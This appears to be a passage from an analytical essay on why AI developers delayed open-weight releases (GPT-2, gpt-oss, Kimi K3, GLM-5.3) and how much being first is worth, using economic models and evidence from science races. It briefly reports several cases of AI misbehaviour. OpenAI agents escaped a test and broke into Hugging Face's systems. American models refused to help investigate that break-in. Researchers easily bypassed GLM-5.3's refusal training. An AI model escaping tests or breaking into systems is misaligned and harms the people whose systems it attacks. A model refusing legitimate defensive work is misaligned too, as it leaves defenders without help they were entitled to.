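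On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third stage, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published OpenGPT-2, a replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They were computer science graduates of Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free. They reported results similar to OpenAI's on standard tests of language prediction.

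Gokaslan and Cohen argued that withholding the weights could not stop anyone with a modest budget, since two beginners had managed without them. They also pointed out that the best tools for detecting machine-written text were large language models, so publishing one would help researchers prepare for abuse that was coming anyway.

The first half of this argument is a version of the claim that one more release adds little harm. But Gokaslan and Cohen's weights were the first of that size to be available, so they were relying on a forecast that others would publish. The groups that had spoken to OpenAI show that others could have published, but also that people who can replicate a model do not always release it. Connor Leahy had decided against publishing his own version only weeks earlier.

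Their argument about detection was stronger, and OpenAI accepted part of it. OpenAI said it published the largest version in November partly to help researchers study how to detect synthetic text.

OpenGPT-2 appeared 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI published its own weights 75 days later. In September, Salesforce published CTRL, a language model of similar size. Withholding GPT-2 protected much less once people could download these models. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release. The rivals' releases therefore did not visibly hurry OpenAI.

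The delay produced information, mainly through the partners, but whether it prevented much harm is less clear. No large surge of machine-written propaganda followed the November release, so the danger was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared in February. This doesn't count against the decision to wait, since OpenAI could not have known it then.

### The two postponements of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss, which it postponed twice. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay until later in the summer for a reason unrelated to safety. He said the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait.

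Altman announced the second postponement on 11 July, when the launch was planned for the following week. He wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", as Gizmodo (2025) reported. He added that OpenAI did not yet know how long the work would take.

Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same day. Some people online guessed that OpenAI was afraid of being outshone, while another rumour was that it had found a serious problem just before the launch. Gizmodo found no confirmation from OpenAI that Kimi K2 was the reason for the delay. The dates alone don't show why OpenAI waited, because a delay for safety tests would look the same from outside as one for commercial reasons.

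Kimi K2 was also an imperfect substitute for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It had about a trillion parameters, whereas the larger gpt-oss model could run on a single processor, so people who wanted a capable model for their modest hardware still had a reason to wait for OpenAI's.

OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's post. OpenAI did some of the safety work in those 25 days, because Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with Kimi K2, which had only just come out. OpenAI could not learn from Kimi K2's release whether publishing such a model was safe, since three weeks is too short for most kinds of harm to become visible. The published results do not separate the tests OpenAI added in July from those it had already planned.

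A bad result could have changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against severe harm before the company deploys a model at the High level, and a developer cannot enforce safeguards on weights that other people hold. If the fine-tuned model had reached High, OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private or make an awkward exception to its own rules. The model stayed below that level, and OpenAI published the weights.

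### Ten days for Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set at the launch. It does not seem to have given a safety reason for the delay. eWeek reported that when Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 in August, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

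A delay like this has ordinary commercial uses. For ten days, people could use the model only through Moonshot, and hosting companies could prepare to offer it themselves.

The gap still allowed outsiders to do some safety work. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on the hosted model four days before Moonshot released the weights. The institutes had found little that called for a postponement, so Moonshot's decision to go ahead does not show that it would have ignored a worse result. But four days would have given it very little time to react to one.

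During the ten days, no rival published open weights that were better at hacking. The closest substitute was GLM-5.2, which had been out since June.

### Why Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. It chose to wait because the model's hacking ability had grown unexpectedly fast, as its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes.

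Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but the model also became much better at turning them into attacks, because doing so earned it rewards in training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that this second improvement was the surprise.

In a WIRED article that traeai reposted, Zhipu acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of attacks.

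Most customers could use the model from the first day through Zhipu's coding subscription, which started at $18 a month. According to eWeek, Zhipu limited the sensitive attack features to vetted partners. The public had to wait to run the model without Zhipu's restrictions or supervision.

The model's scores beside those of Kimi K3, the best open-weight alternative at hacking, show how much was at stake.

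| Test, as reported by Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed out of 869, shorter time limit | 105 | 36 |

Kimi K3 was already a good substitute for people who only wanted to find flaws, but not for those who wanted working attacks, so Zhipu could not excuse its release by pointing to equivalent weights. Zhipu adjusted the ExploitGym time limit for how fast each model produces text, which may explain some of the gap in results, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

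### What the two weeks achieved

Zhipu said it would use the time for safety evaluation and for strengthening the model's protections. It said it had set up systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

Only the last of these helps once the weights are out. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

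The refusal training did not achieve much, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past the published model's safeguards a month later. The two weeks may still have strengthened those safeguards somewhat, but nobody outside Zhipu knows how weak they were on 14 August.

Almost nothing about the evaluation is public. The model card that came with the weights describes benchmark settings in great detail, including the time limits and the websites the model could visit, but gives no findings from the two weeks. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* concluded the day after publication that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved. Zhipu may have found nothing alarming, or it may have found and fixed a problem. Zhipu could have said which without revealing details useful to attackers.

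More thorough outside evidence came too late to affect the release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 34 days after the launch, and Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. To take these results into account, Zhipu would have had to delay the release by five to seven weeks and give the testers suitable access in the meantime.

### The 2,436 vulnerabilities

Zhipu also announced that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. It had worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that one of the flaws was in code written 40 years ago.

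Zhipu reported these flaws on the day it announced the two-week delay, so the partners must have found them before the delay began. The delay's possible benefit was time to fix them.

Zhipu gained little by waiting. On 18 August, its public register listed 53 vulnerabilities as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. An embargo usually means that the people who maintain the software know about a flaw but the public does not. If Zhipu disclosed flaws only after maintainers had fixed them, about 2 per cent were fixed by then. But the register does not show how many maintainers had released a patch, and no count for 28 August has been found.

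Anthropic's similar programme gives an idea of how quickly maintainers fix flaws. Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that by 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that they had patched. If Anthropic reported these flaws evenly from 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview, maintainers fixed about 4 per cent of the reported flaws still open every two weeks. At that rate, they would have fixed about 95 of Zhipu's 2,436 flaws between the launch and the end of the delay.

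This is a rough estimate, because maintainers may have patched flaws without Anthropic hearing of it, and Zhipu's partners may have reported theirs well before the launch. Even so, maintainers would have had to work many times faster to fix most of the flaws in two weeks, and the patches would have protected only the users who installed them.

The unpatched flaws matter because attackers could now download the model that had helped to find them, although they might not easily find the same ones. More than half of the entries in the register came from a single company, Clouditera Security, and noze argues that the total reflects an organised disclosure programme as well as a model. Checking a model's findings also takes a lot of expert work. In the research behind CyberGym, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed new vulnerabilities. Even so, defenders have to deal with every serious flaw because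 an attacker may need only one.

Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's partners several months with Mythos Preview before comparable weights appeared. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu's partners may have had GLM-5.3 for some time before the launch, but the delay itself added only 14 days.

### Brockman's warning and the release

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he linked to Zhipu's launch page.

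Brockman had a commercial interest in discouraging a free competitor, and the timing was awkward for OpenAI because a few weeks earlier its own AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because American models had refused to help. The episode supports both Brockman's point that capable models are dangerous and Zhipu's point that defenders need them, but it does not help much in deciding how long Zhipu should have waited.

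Zhipu released its weights on schedule, but accounts of the exact date differ. noze's later *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, KIberblick gives the 28th, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on the 29th, in *GLM-5.3*, that Zhipu had announced the download the previous evening. The 28th is more likely, since it matches Zhipu's own announcement and is the day other developers began offering compressed copies. Zhipu may have uploaded the files on the 25th and made them public later, which would explain the difference. Counting from the 28th, comparable weights came out 143 days after Mythos Preview instead of 140.

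One visible change in GLM-5.3 was its licence. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The new licence is nearly as permissive, but companies that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Zhipu decides what the review involves.

The clause is oddly targeted for a safety measure. It requires review only from very large cloud companies, which can monitor their customers and ban the dangerous ones. Smaller hosts and anyone who runs the model privately need no review. Zhipu presents the clause as a matter of security, but it may be more useful to the company for bargaining with big competitors.

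By 2 September people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times, according to noze, and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,000 times. Zhipu had published Flash at about the same time under the plain MIT licence.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. This is mildly reassuring, but less than six weeks had passed, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

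### The four delays compared

| | GPT-2 | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | 264 days for the largest version | 25 days after the July postponement | 10 days | 14 days |
| Reason given | Misuse of generated text | More safety tests | Apparently no safety reason | Unexpected growth in hacking ability |
| Comparable weights meanwhile | OpenGPT-2 after 189 days, then CTRL | Kimi K2, on the day of the postponement | None at hacking | Kimi K3 for finding flaws, none for building attacks |
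| What people learned or did | Partners studied credibility, propaganda and detection | OpenAI compared the model with new rivals | Two government institutes tested the hosted model | Partners tested the model, with no published findings |
| End date fixed in advance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visible effect on the decision | Findings supported the last stage | Tests supported publication | None | None on the date |

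A rival's release did not clearly make a developer publish sooner in any of the four cases. OpenAI kept to its staged release of GPT-2 after OpenGPT-2 came out, and it took another 25 days to release gpt-oss after Kimi K2 came out. This counts somewhat against the view that developers rush whenever a rival is close. But in both cases the rival had already published, and in the preemption models a follower then has no reason to hurry. Those models predict haste before a rival's release, and Moonshot and Zhipu, which had the most similar rivals, did set the shortest delays.

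All four developers eventually published, but this is weak evidence of how often waiting leads to publication. If a developer waits and then decides against publishing, its model stays closed, and outsiders may never learn that it considered publishing.

### Whether a wait could have ended without publication

Waiting has option value only if the developer might do something different afterwards. OpenAI's delays met this condition. In 2019 it had made no promise to publish the largest GPT-2, so it could have stopped after any stage. In 2025 it gave no new date for gpt-oss, and a bad test result could have triggered one of its rules.

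It is less clear that the other two delays gained anything. Moonshot and Zhipu both announced when the weights would come out, and neither seems to have said what result would change its mind. If a developer is certain to publish on the announced date, its delay has no option value in the strict sense. In the worked example, such a delay lowers the release's value to society from 4 to 3.8, because the same release comes one period later.

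However, a promised date is not a physical constraint. Zhipu could have broken its promise if its partners had found something terrible. Write k for the chance that a developer would cancel after a bad result. If the test always detects the danger, waiting is worth

0.95 × (24 − 20 × (1 − k)) = 3.8 + 19k

This exceeds 4 once k is above about 1 per cent. If the 5 per cent discount is for a whole year, a two-week delay loses so little value that a 1-in-2,500 chance of cancelling is enough to justify it. A short wait can be worth more to society than publishing at once even if the developer is not very willing to cancel.

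The same formula applies if the developer never cancels the release but uses the time to reduce the harm, by strengthening safeguards or giving defenders a head start. Here k is the share of the expected harm that the wait removes. Zhipu's two-week delay could easily have passed this test, even if maintainers patched only 4 per cent of the flaws and the safeguards barely improved. The calculation includes only the discount as a drawback of waiting, so it leaves out people who urgently needed the weights, but few of them can have suffered much in two weeks.

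A better criticism is that Zhipu ended its delay too early. Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking on 23 October, so Zhipu could have waited until then without losing that lead. At the pace of Anthropic's programme, maintainers would have patched about 18 per cent of the flaws in those ten weeks, or roughly 435 instead of 95. If CAISI and Anthropic had tested the hosted version, Zhipu could also have read their findings before deciding whether to publish the weights.

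Zhipu could not have known in August that its rivals would take so long, but it did not need to choose a release date ten weeks ahead. It could have announced a minimum delay of two weeks, named the test results or the number of patches it wanted to see before release, and extended the delay for as long as no rival had published a model equally good at building attacks. Partners would still have known the earliest date by which they had to be ready.

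## How much being first is worth

Zhipu could probably have held GLM-5.3 back longer and lost little, but a developer with closer rivals has to consider how much it would lose by coming second. That loss depends on the follower's share of the leader's reward, k. A developer that comes second loses nothing if k is 1 and the entire reward if k is 0.

Nobody seems to have measured k for open weights. But there is plenty of data on whether early leaders in open models kept their users, and economists have studied what happens to people who lose races in other fields.

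### Llama's lost lead

Meta published the first Llama model in February 2023. The Llama family stayed ahead of Alibaba's Qwen in total downloads until September 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of who uses open models. How much of its popularity Llama has kept since then depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Llama as a share of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers that used one family of models | 22.0% | 8.6% | 39% |
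| Modified versions on Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | About 32,000 | 21% |
| Downloads in six months, August 2026 | 3 billion | 227 million (all of Meta's models) | 8% |

The figures for papers come from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Constellation Research relayed Hugging Face's count of modified versions, and Zhang (2026) reported its download figures in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*.

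Llama declined even more on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Its share of the text that open models processed there fell from a peak of 37.4 per cent to almost nothing by August 2025, according to BestHub's summary of *The ATOM Report*.

These differences probably reflect how hard it is to switch models. A programmer on OpenRouter can switch by editing one line of code. A scientist may stay with an old model so that new results are comparable with earlier ones, and a company that has fine-tuned a model would have to repeat the work. *The ATOM Report* found that Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10 per cent of new modified versions despite few recent releases. Being early therefore has some lasting value, though not enough to protect a leader whose models fall behind. The French company Mistral also lost its lead. BestHub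 puts its share of modified versions at 57 per cent in 2023, but by early 2026 even DeepSeek had overtaken it.

Sources count downloads and modified versions differently, so comparisons within one source are safer than comparisons between sources. *The ATOM Report* gives Qwen 942 million downloads in its whole history up to March 2026, less than a third of the total Hugging Face reported for six months. The Qwen team claims more than 300,000 modified versions, about twice Hugging Face's count.

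Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), so download totals are of little use to a developer deciding whether to publish a large model like Kimi K3. *The ATOM Report* found that Qwen had a significant lead in every size class except the largest.

### Developers that came late

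Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, two months after Llama 3.1. In 2025, people downloaded the smaller Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times, according to AI World. The two-month delay therefore didn't stop Qwen2.5 from getting more downloads. But the models differed in size and quality, so this comparison can't show how Qwen2.5 would have done if it had come first.

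OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, after Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen had built large followings. People downloaded it 79 million times within months, according to BestHub, and *The ATOM Report* found that it soon had more users than the models of long-established developers such as Mistral. Scientists were slower to adopt it. It appeared in only 0.7 per cent of the papers that used a single model family, although many of their authors had probably chosen their models before it existed.

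OpenAI's fame must have helped, and a lesser-known company might have done worse. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that few people had adopted the models of newer entrants such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, although they were strong.

A good release can still win users quickly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on OpenRouter, found that use jumped when DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out and that the new models largely kept their gains. Chinese open models' share of weekly use rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. By mid-November 2026, Chinese models were processing 119 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter and had led for 29 weeks in a row, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

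The newest count comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), published on 30 November. Qwen then had more than 170,000 modified versions, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). That is about the total expected if people had kept adding 180 to 210 a day, as they did in the first seven months of the year. Qwen's growth did not visibly slow after the release of GLM-5.3 in late August.

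Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published in August, became popular faster than any earlier model on the site, with more than 13,000 likes in its first month. But likes are a poor guide to how much a model is used. In mid-August, The AI Wire reported that no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded. Turnover is faster among models that generate text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that five of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were less than a year old.

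Llama's decline does not give a value for k, because Qwen overtook it with newer models over several years, and k concerns two similar models released weeks or months apart. Still, Llama and Mistral would have kept far more users if being first locked users in permanently.

### What a developer gains from openness

Developers don't earn money from downloads of their model weights, so they must benefit from publishing in other ways. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated an economic model in which companies choose how open to make their AI models and other developers then choose which ones to build on. They found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. The other benefits come later, as outside developers fine-tune the model and build applications, the company learns from their work, and its next model improves and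 attracts more users.

If this is right, a small early lead could grow, because the company with the most users learns the most. Coming second would then be worse than you would expect from the first few months of downloads. But Llama had this advantage for more than two years and lost its lead anyway. Rivals can also learn some of what the leader learns by studying the public work that outsiders do with its model.

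The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the companies made the best choices available to them. Jamison and Yu set the costs of openness to fit that assumption, then attributed whatever the immediate benefits could not explain to long-term value. In this model, a company that published weights by mistake or for prestige would appear to have excellent long-term prospects. Jamison and Yu call the estimates preliminary.

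Jamison and Yu review work by other economists, who find that openness pays when a company can sell something alongside the free model, such as hosting. Income from these sales depends less on being first. For example, Lambert (2026) writes in *Open Language Models* that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement. A company that releases later can also ask hosts for payment if they want its model. Openness may not pay very well for anyone, though. Hedlin notes that some developers of open models have struggled to raise capital because investors are wary of a free product.

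### What scientists lose when a rival publishes first

The best measurement of k comes from biology. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein studied teams working out the three-dimensional shapes of the same proteins. A team is scooped when another team publishes the same discovery first.

Races to publish first are usually hard to study, because scooped teams often give up and leave no record. Protein researchers, however, must upload the structures they find to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive keeps each structure hidden for some months, usually until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see the others' work. The teams had already finished their research, and who won was largely unpredictable,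 so any later difference between winners and losers was probably due to the order of publication.

Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. The typical split was 56 per cent for the winner and 44 per cent for the loser, so k was about 0.79. Most of the loss came from publishing in less prestigious journals. Scooped scientists also received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and this loss was about twice as large for novices as for veterans.

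The citation loss grew with the delay between papers. Papers published within a month of each other had equal citations, while those published eight months after the winning paper had about half as many as it did. Slower teams may have differed in other ways, so Hill and Stein treat this pattern with caution.

Reputation mattered as much as order. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it got 65 per cent of the citations, which makes k about 0.54. When the little-known laboratory won, it got 46 per cent, so the well-known laboratory got more citations despite coming second. OpenAI's success with gpt-oss fits this pattern, and so does the slow adoption of newer Chinese developers' models.

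Hill and Stein then surveyed 822 structural biologists. On average, the biologists expected a scooped paper to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, which implies a k of 0.41. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent. The actual rate in the archive was 3 per cent overall and 8 per cent for projects like the one in the survey question. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

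These beliefs are enough to change a decision. In the earlier example of a developer that bears a fifth of the harm, they make waiting worth 0.8 less than publishing an untested model at once. With the figures for similar projects in the archive, where the loss of citations was about 14 per cent, waiting is worth 2.5 more. A developer could therefore rush because it is wrong about its rivals, even if it has nothing to gain by rushing. Nobody has surveyed AI developers in this way.

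### What haste does to quality

Competition made the biologists' work worse. A second paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), ranked proteins by how many citations their structures could be expected to attract, given what was known about each protein beforehand. Proteins near the top of the ranking were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished the top-ranked structures more than two months faster, and the quality of the results was lower by 0.7 standard deviations, a large difference.

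Even if promising proteins are harder to work on, that alone cannot explain why quality fell as a protein's promise rose. Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many different proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less with promise in these groups' work. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer checks.

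Later teams repaired most of the poor protein structures, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The problem is worse for AI because a safer model does not remove a dangerous one that people have already downloaded, whereas a better protein structure replaces a bad one.

Together, the two papers suggest that a race can do damage even without a large first-mover advantage. The actual penalty for not being first was modest, but scientists who expected a much larger one cut corners.

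### Haste in the laboratory and in property development

Anderson and colleagues tested the extreme case in which k is zero. In their experiment, the value of an investment started at 50 points, moved at random with an upward trend, and could disappear at any moment. Each player had a private cost of 50 to 80 points. The players spent 10 rounds investing alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything.

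Half of the players faced conditions that made waiting more valuable. Playing alone, they typically invested at 87 points, while the other half invested at about 80. In groups of three, both halves invested at 66 or 67, so players with rivals no longer responded to how much waiting was worth. The player with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time.

In rounds where the value rose high enough to reveal most players' choices, the average player at first demanded a profit of 7 or 8 points, but accepted less with practice. The players were students who earned about $20 each, and the experiment cannot show whether k is close to zero for AI.

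Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. If waiting has option value, developers should wait longer to build when prices are more uncertain, and they did. A one-standard-deviation rise in the volatility of local prices reduced the chance that a developer would build in a given month by 13 per cent, about as much as a 9 per cent fall in prices did.

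Competition weakened this effect. The average project had 23 potential rivals within a kilometre over the following four years. With 50 per cent more rivals than that, the same rise in volatility reduced the chance of building by only 9 per cent, and for the 5 per cent of projects with the most rivals it made almost no difference. The number of rivals had little effect on timing except that it made developers less willing to wait when prices were uncertain.

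This counts against Novy-Marx's argument that differences between plots of land protect the value of waiting, at least in the most crowded neighbourhoods. But a project would need about 60 rivals to remove the effect, if the trend in Bulan and colleagues' figures is a straight line. Only a handful of companies publish leading open models, although each can take far more of the market than one block of flats can.

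### How long a test is worth running

In the private example, a developer that tests first gains 2.8 if no rival publishes in the meantime. If a rival does publish first, the developer loses 22.8 × (1 − k) of its expected reward. Waiting therefore stops paying when the chance of a rival's release exceeds

2.8/(22.8 × (1 − k))

The table uses the values of k from biology and from the experiment. The last two columns show the longest test worth running if a rival is a year away on average, and if it is nine weeks away. Nine weeks is the rough estimate for leading open models at hacking in the summer of 2026.

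| Follower's share, k | Where the value comes from | Highest chance of a rival at which waiting pays | Longest test, rival a year away | Longest test, rival nine weeks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules of the laboratory experiment | 0.12 | 7 weeks | 8 days |
| 0.3 | Original example | 0.18 | 10 weeks | 12 days |
| 0.41 | What biologists expect | 0.21 | 12 weeks | 15 days |
| 0.54 | Little-known team beaten by a famous one | 0.27 | 16 weeks | 20 days |
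| 0.79 | Average scooped team | 0.58 | 46 weeks | 8 weeks |

The limit is much more sensitive to k when k is high. Raising k from 0 to 0.4 adds only about 0.08 to the limit, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4 and brings the limit to 0.61. A developer that knows its share is below a half does not need a precise figure, because it can justify only a short test either way.

The table treats k as fixed, but it should depend on how far behind the follower is. A developer that runs a two-week test and then publishes can't be more than two weeks behind a rival that appeared during the test. Suppose that two models are equally good, that users divide equally between them once both are out, and that a better model replaces both L days after the first release. If the follower is d days late, its share of the leader's reward is

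k = (L − d)/(L + d)

If a better model comes out after 60 days, k is 0.62 for a follower that is two weeks late and 0.33 for one that is 30 days late. If the better model takes 180 days, k is 0.86 and 0.71, respectively.

When a rival is nine weeks away on average, the chance that it publishes within two weeks is about 20 per cent. If k is fixed at 0.3, the highest chance that justifies waiting is 18 per cent, so the developer should not wait. If k is 0.62, that limit rises to 32 per cent and the two-week test is worth running. A 30-day test is worth running if models last 180 days, but not if they last only 60. Waiting is safer when models are replaced slowly, because the developer has more time to collect the reward from a late release.

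The equal division of users is the weakest assumption. People who have already built something on the leader's model may not switch to one that is no better, which would make k lower. k would be higher for a famous developer. For established companies whose models come out a few weeks apart, a k between 0.5 and 0.85 seems more plausible than the original 0.3, but this is a guess based mostly on evidence from proteins.

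### Differences between these settings and AI

A scientist can easily cite both papers, while a company usually builds a product on one main model, which would make k lower for AI than for biology. However, two AI models always differ in price, size, languages or skills, whereas two teams that solve the same protein get the same answer. Some users will therefore prefer the follower's model even though it came out second, which makes k higher.

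The scooped teams also had no real choice about timing. They had finished their work and were waiting for journals, whereas a developer that waits can use the time to improve its model. Hill and Stein studied a second set of teams that learned of a rival's paper before they had finished. Those teams took 1.4 years longer on average, added more results and used the winner's structure to help complete their own, but still received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winner. An AI developer that delayed that long would be releasing an outdated model.

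### Data that would settle the size of the advantage

Researchers could measure k for open weights by copying Hill and Stein's design. They would find pairs of models of similar size and ability that different developers published within a few months of each other, and compare how many people used each over the following year. Much of the data already exists. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's complete download history, which goes back to June 2020, and OpenRouter records which models its customers use each week.

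The hardest part of measuring the value of being first would be showing that the release order was accidental. A developer with a better model may choose to publish sooner, and then the benefits of the model's quality would look like benefits of being first. Planned release dates would help researchers identify delays, especially those caused by something unrelated to the model, such as a hardware fault. Companies would have to share these dates with researchers, along with their hosting revenue, since developers care about more than downloads.

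The number of pairs researchers would need depends on k. Suppose that two similar models typically differ in popularity by a factor of 2.7 for reasons unrelated to which was released first. If k is as low as 0.3, fewer than ten pairs would probably be enough to detect the advantage of being first. If k is 0.79, researchers would need about 140. There are not yet that many pairs of leading open models, but there may be enough pairs of smaller models.
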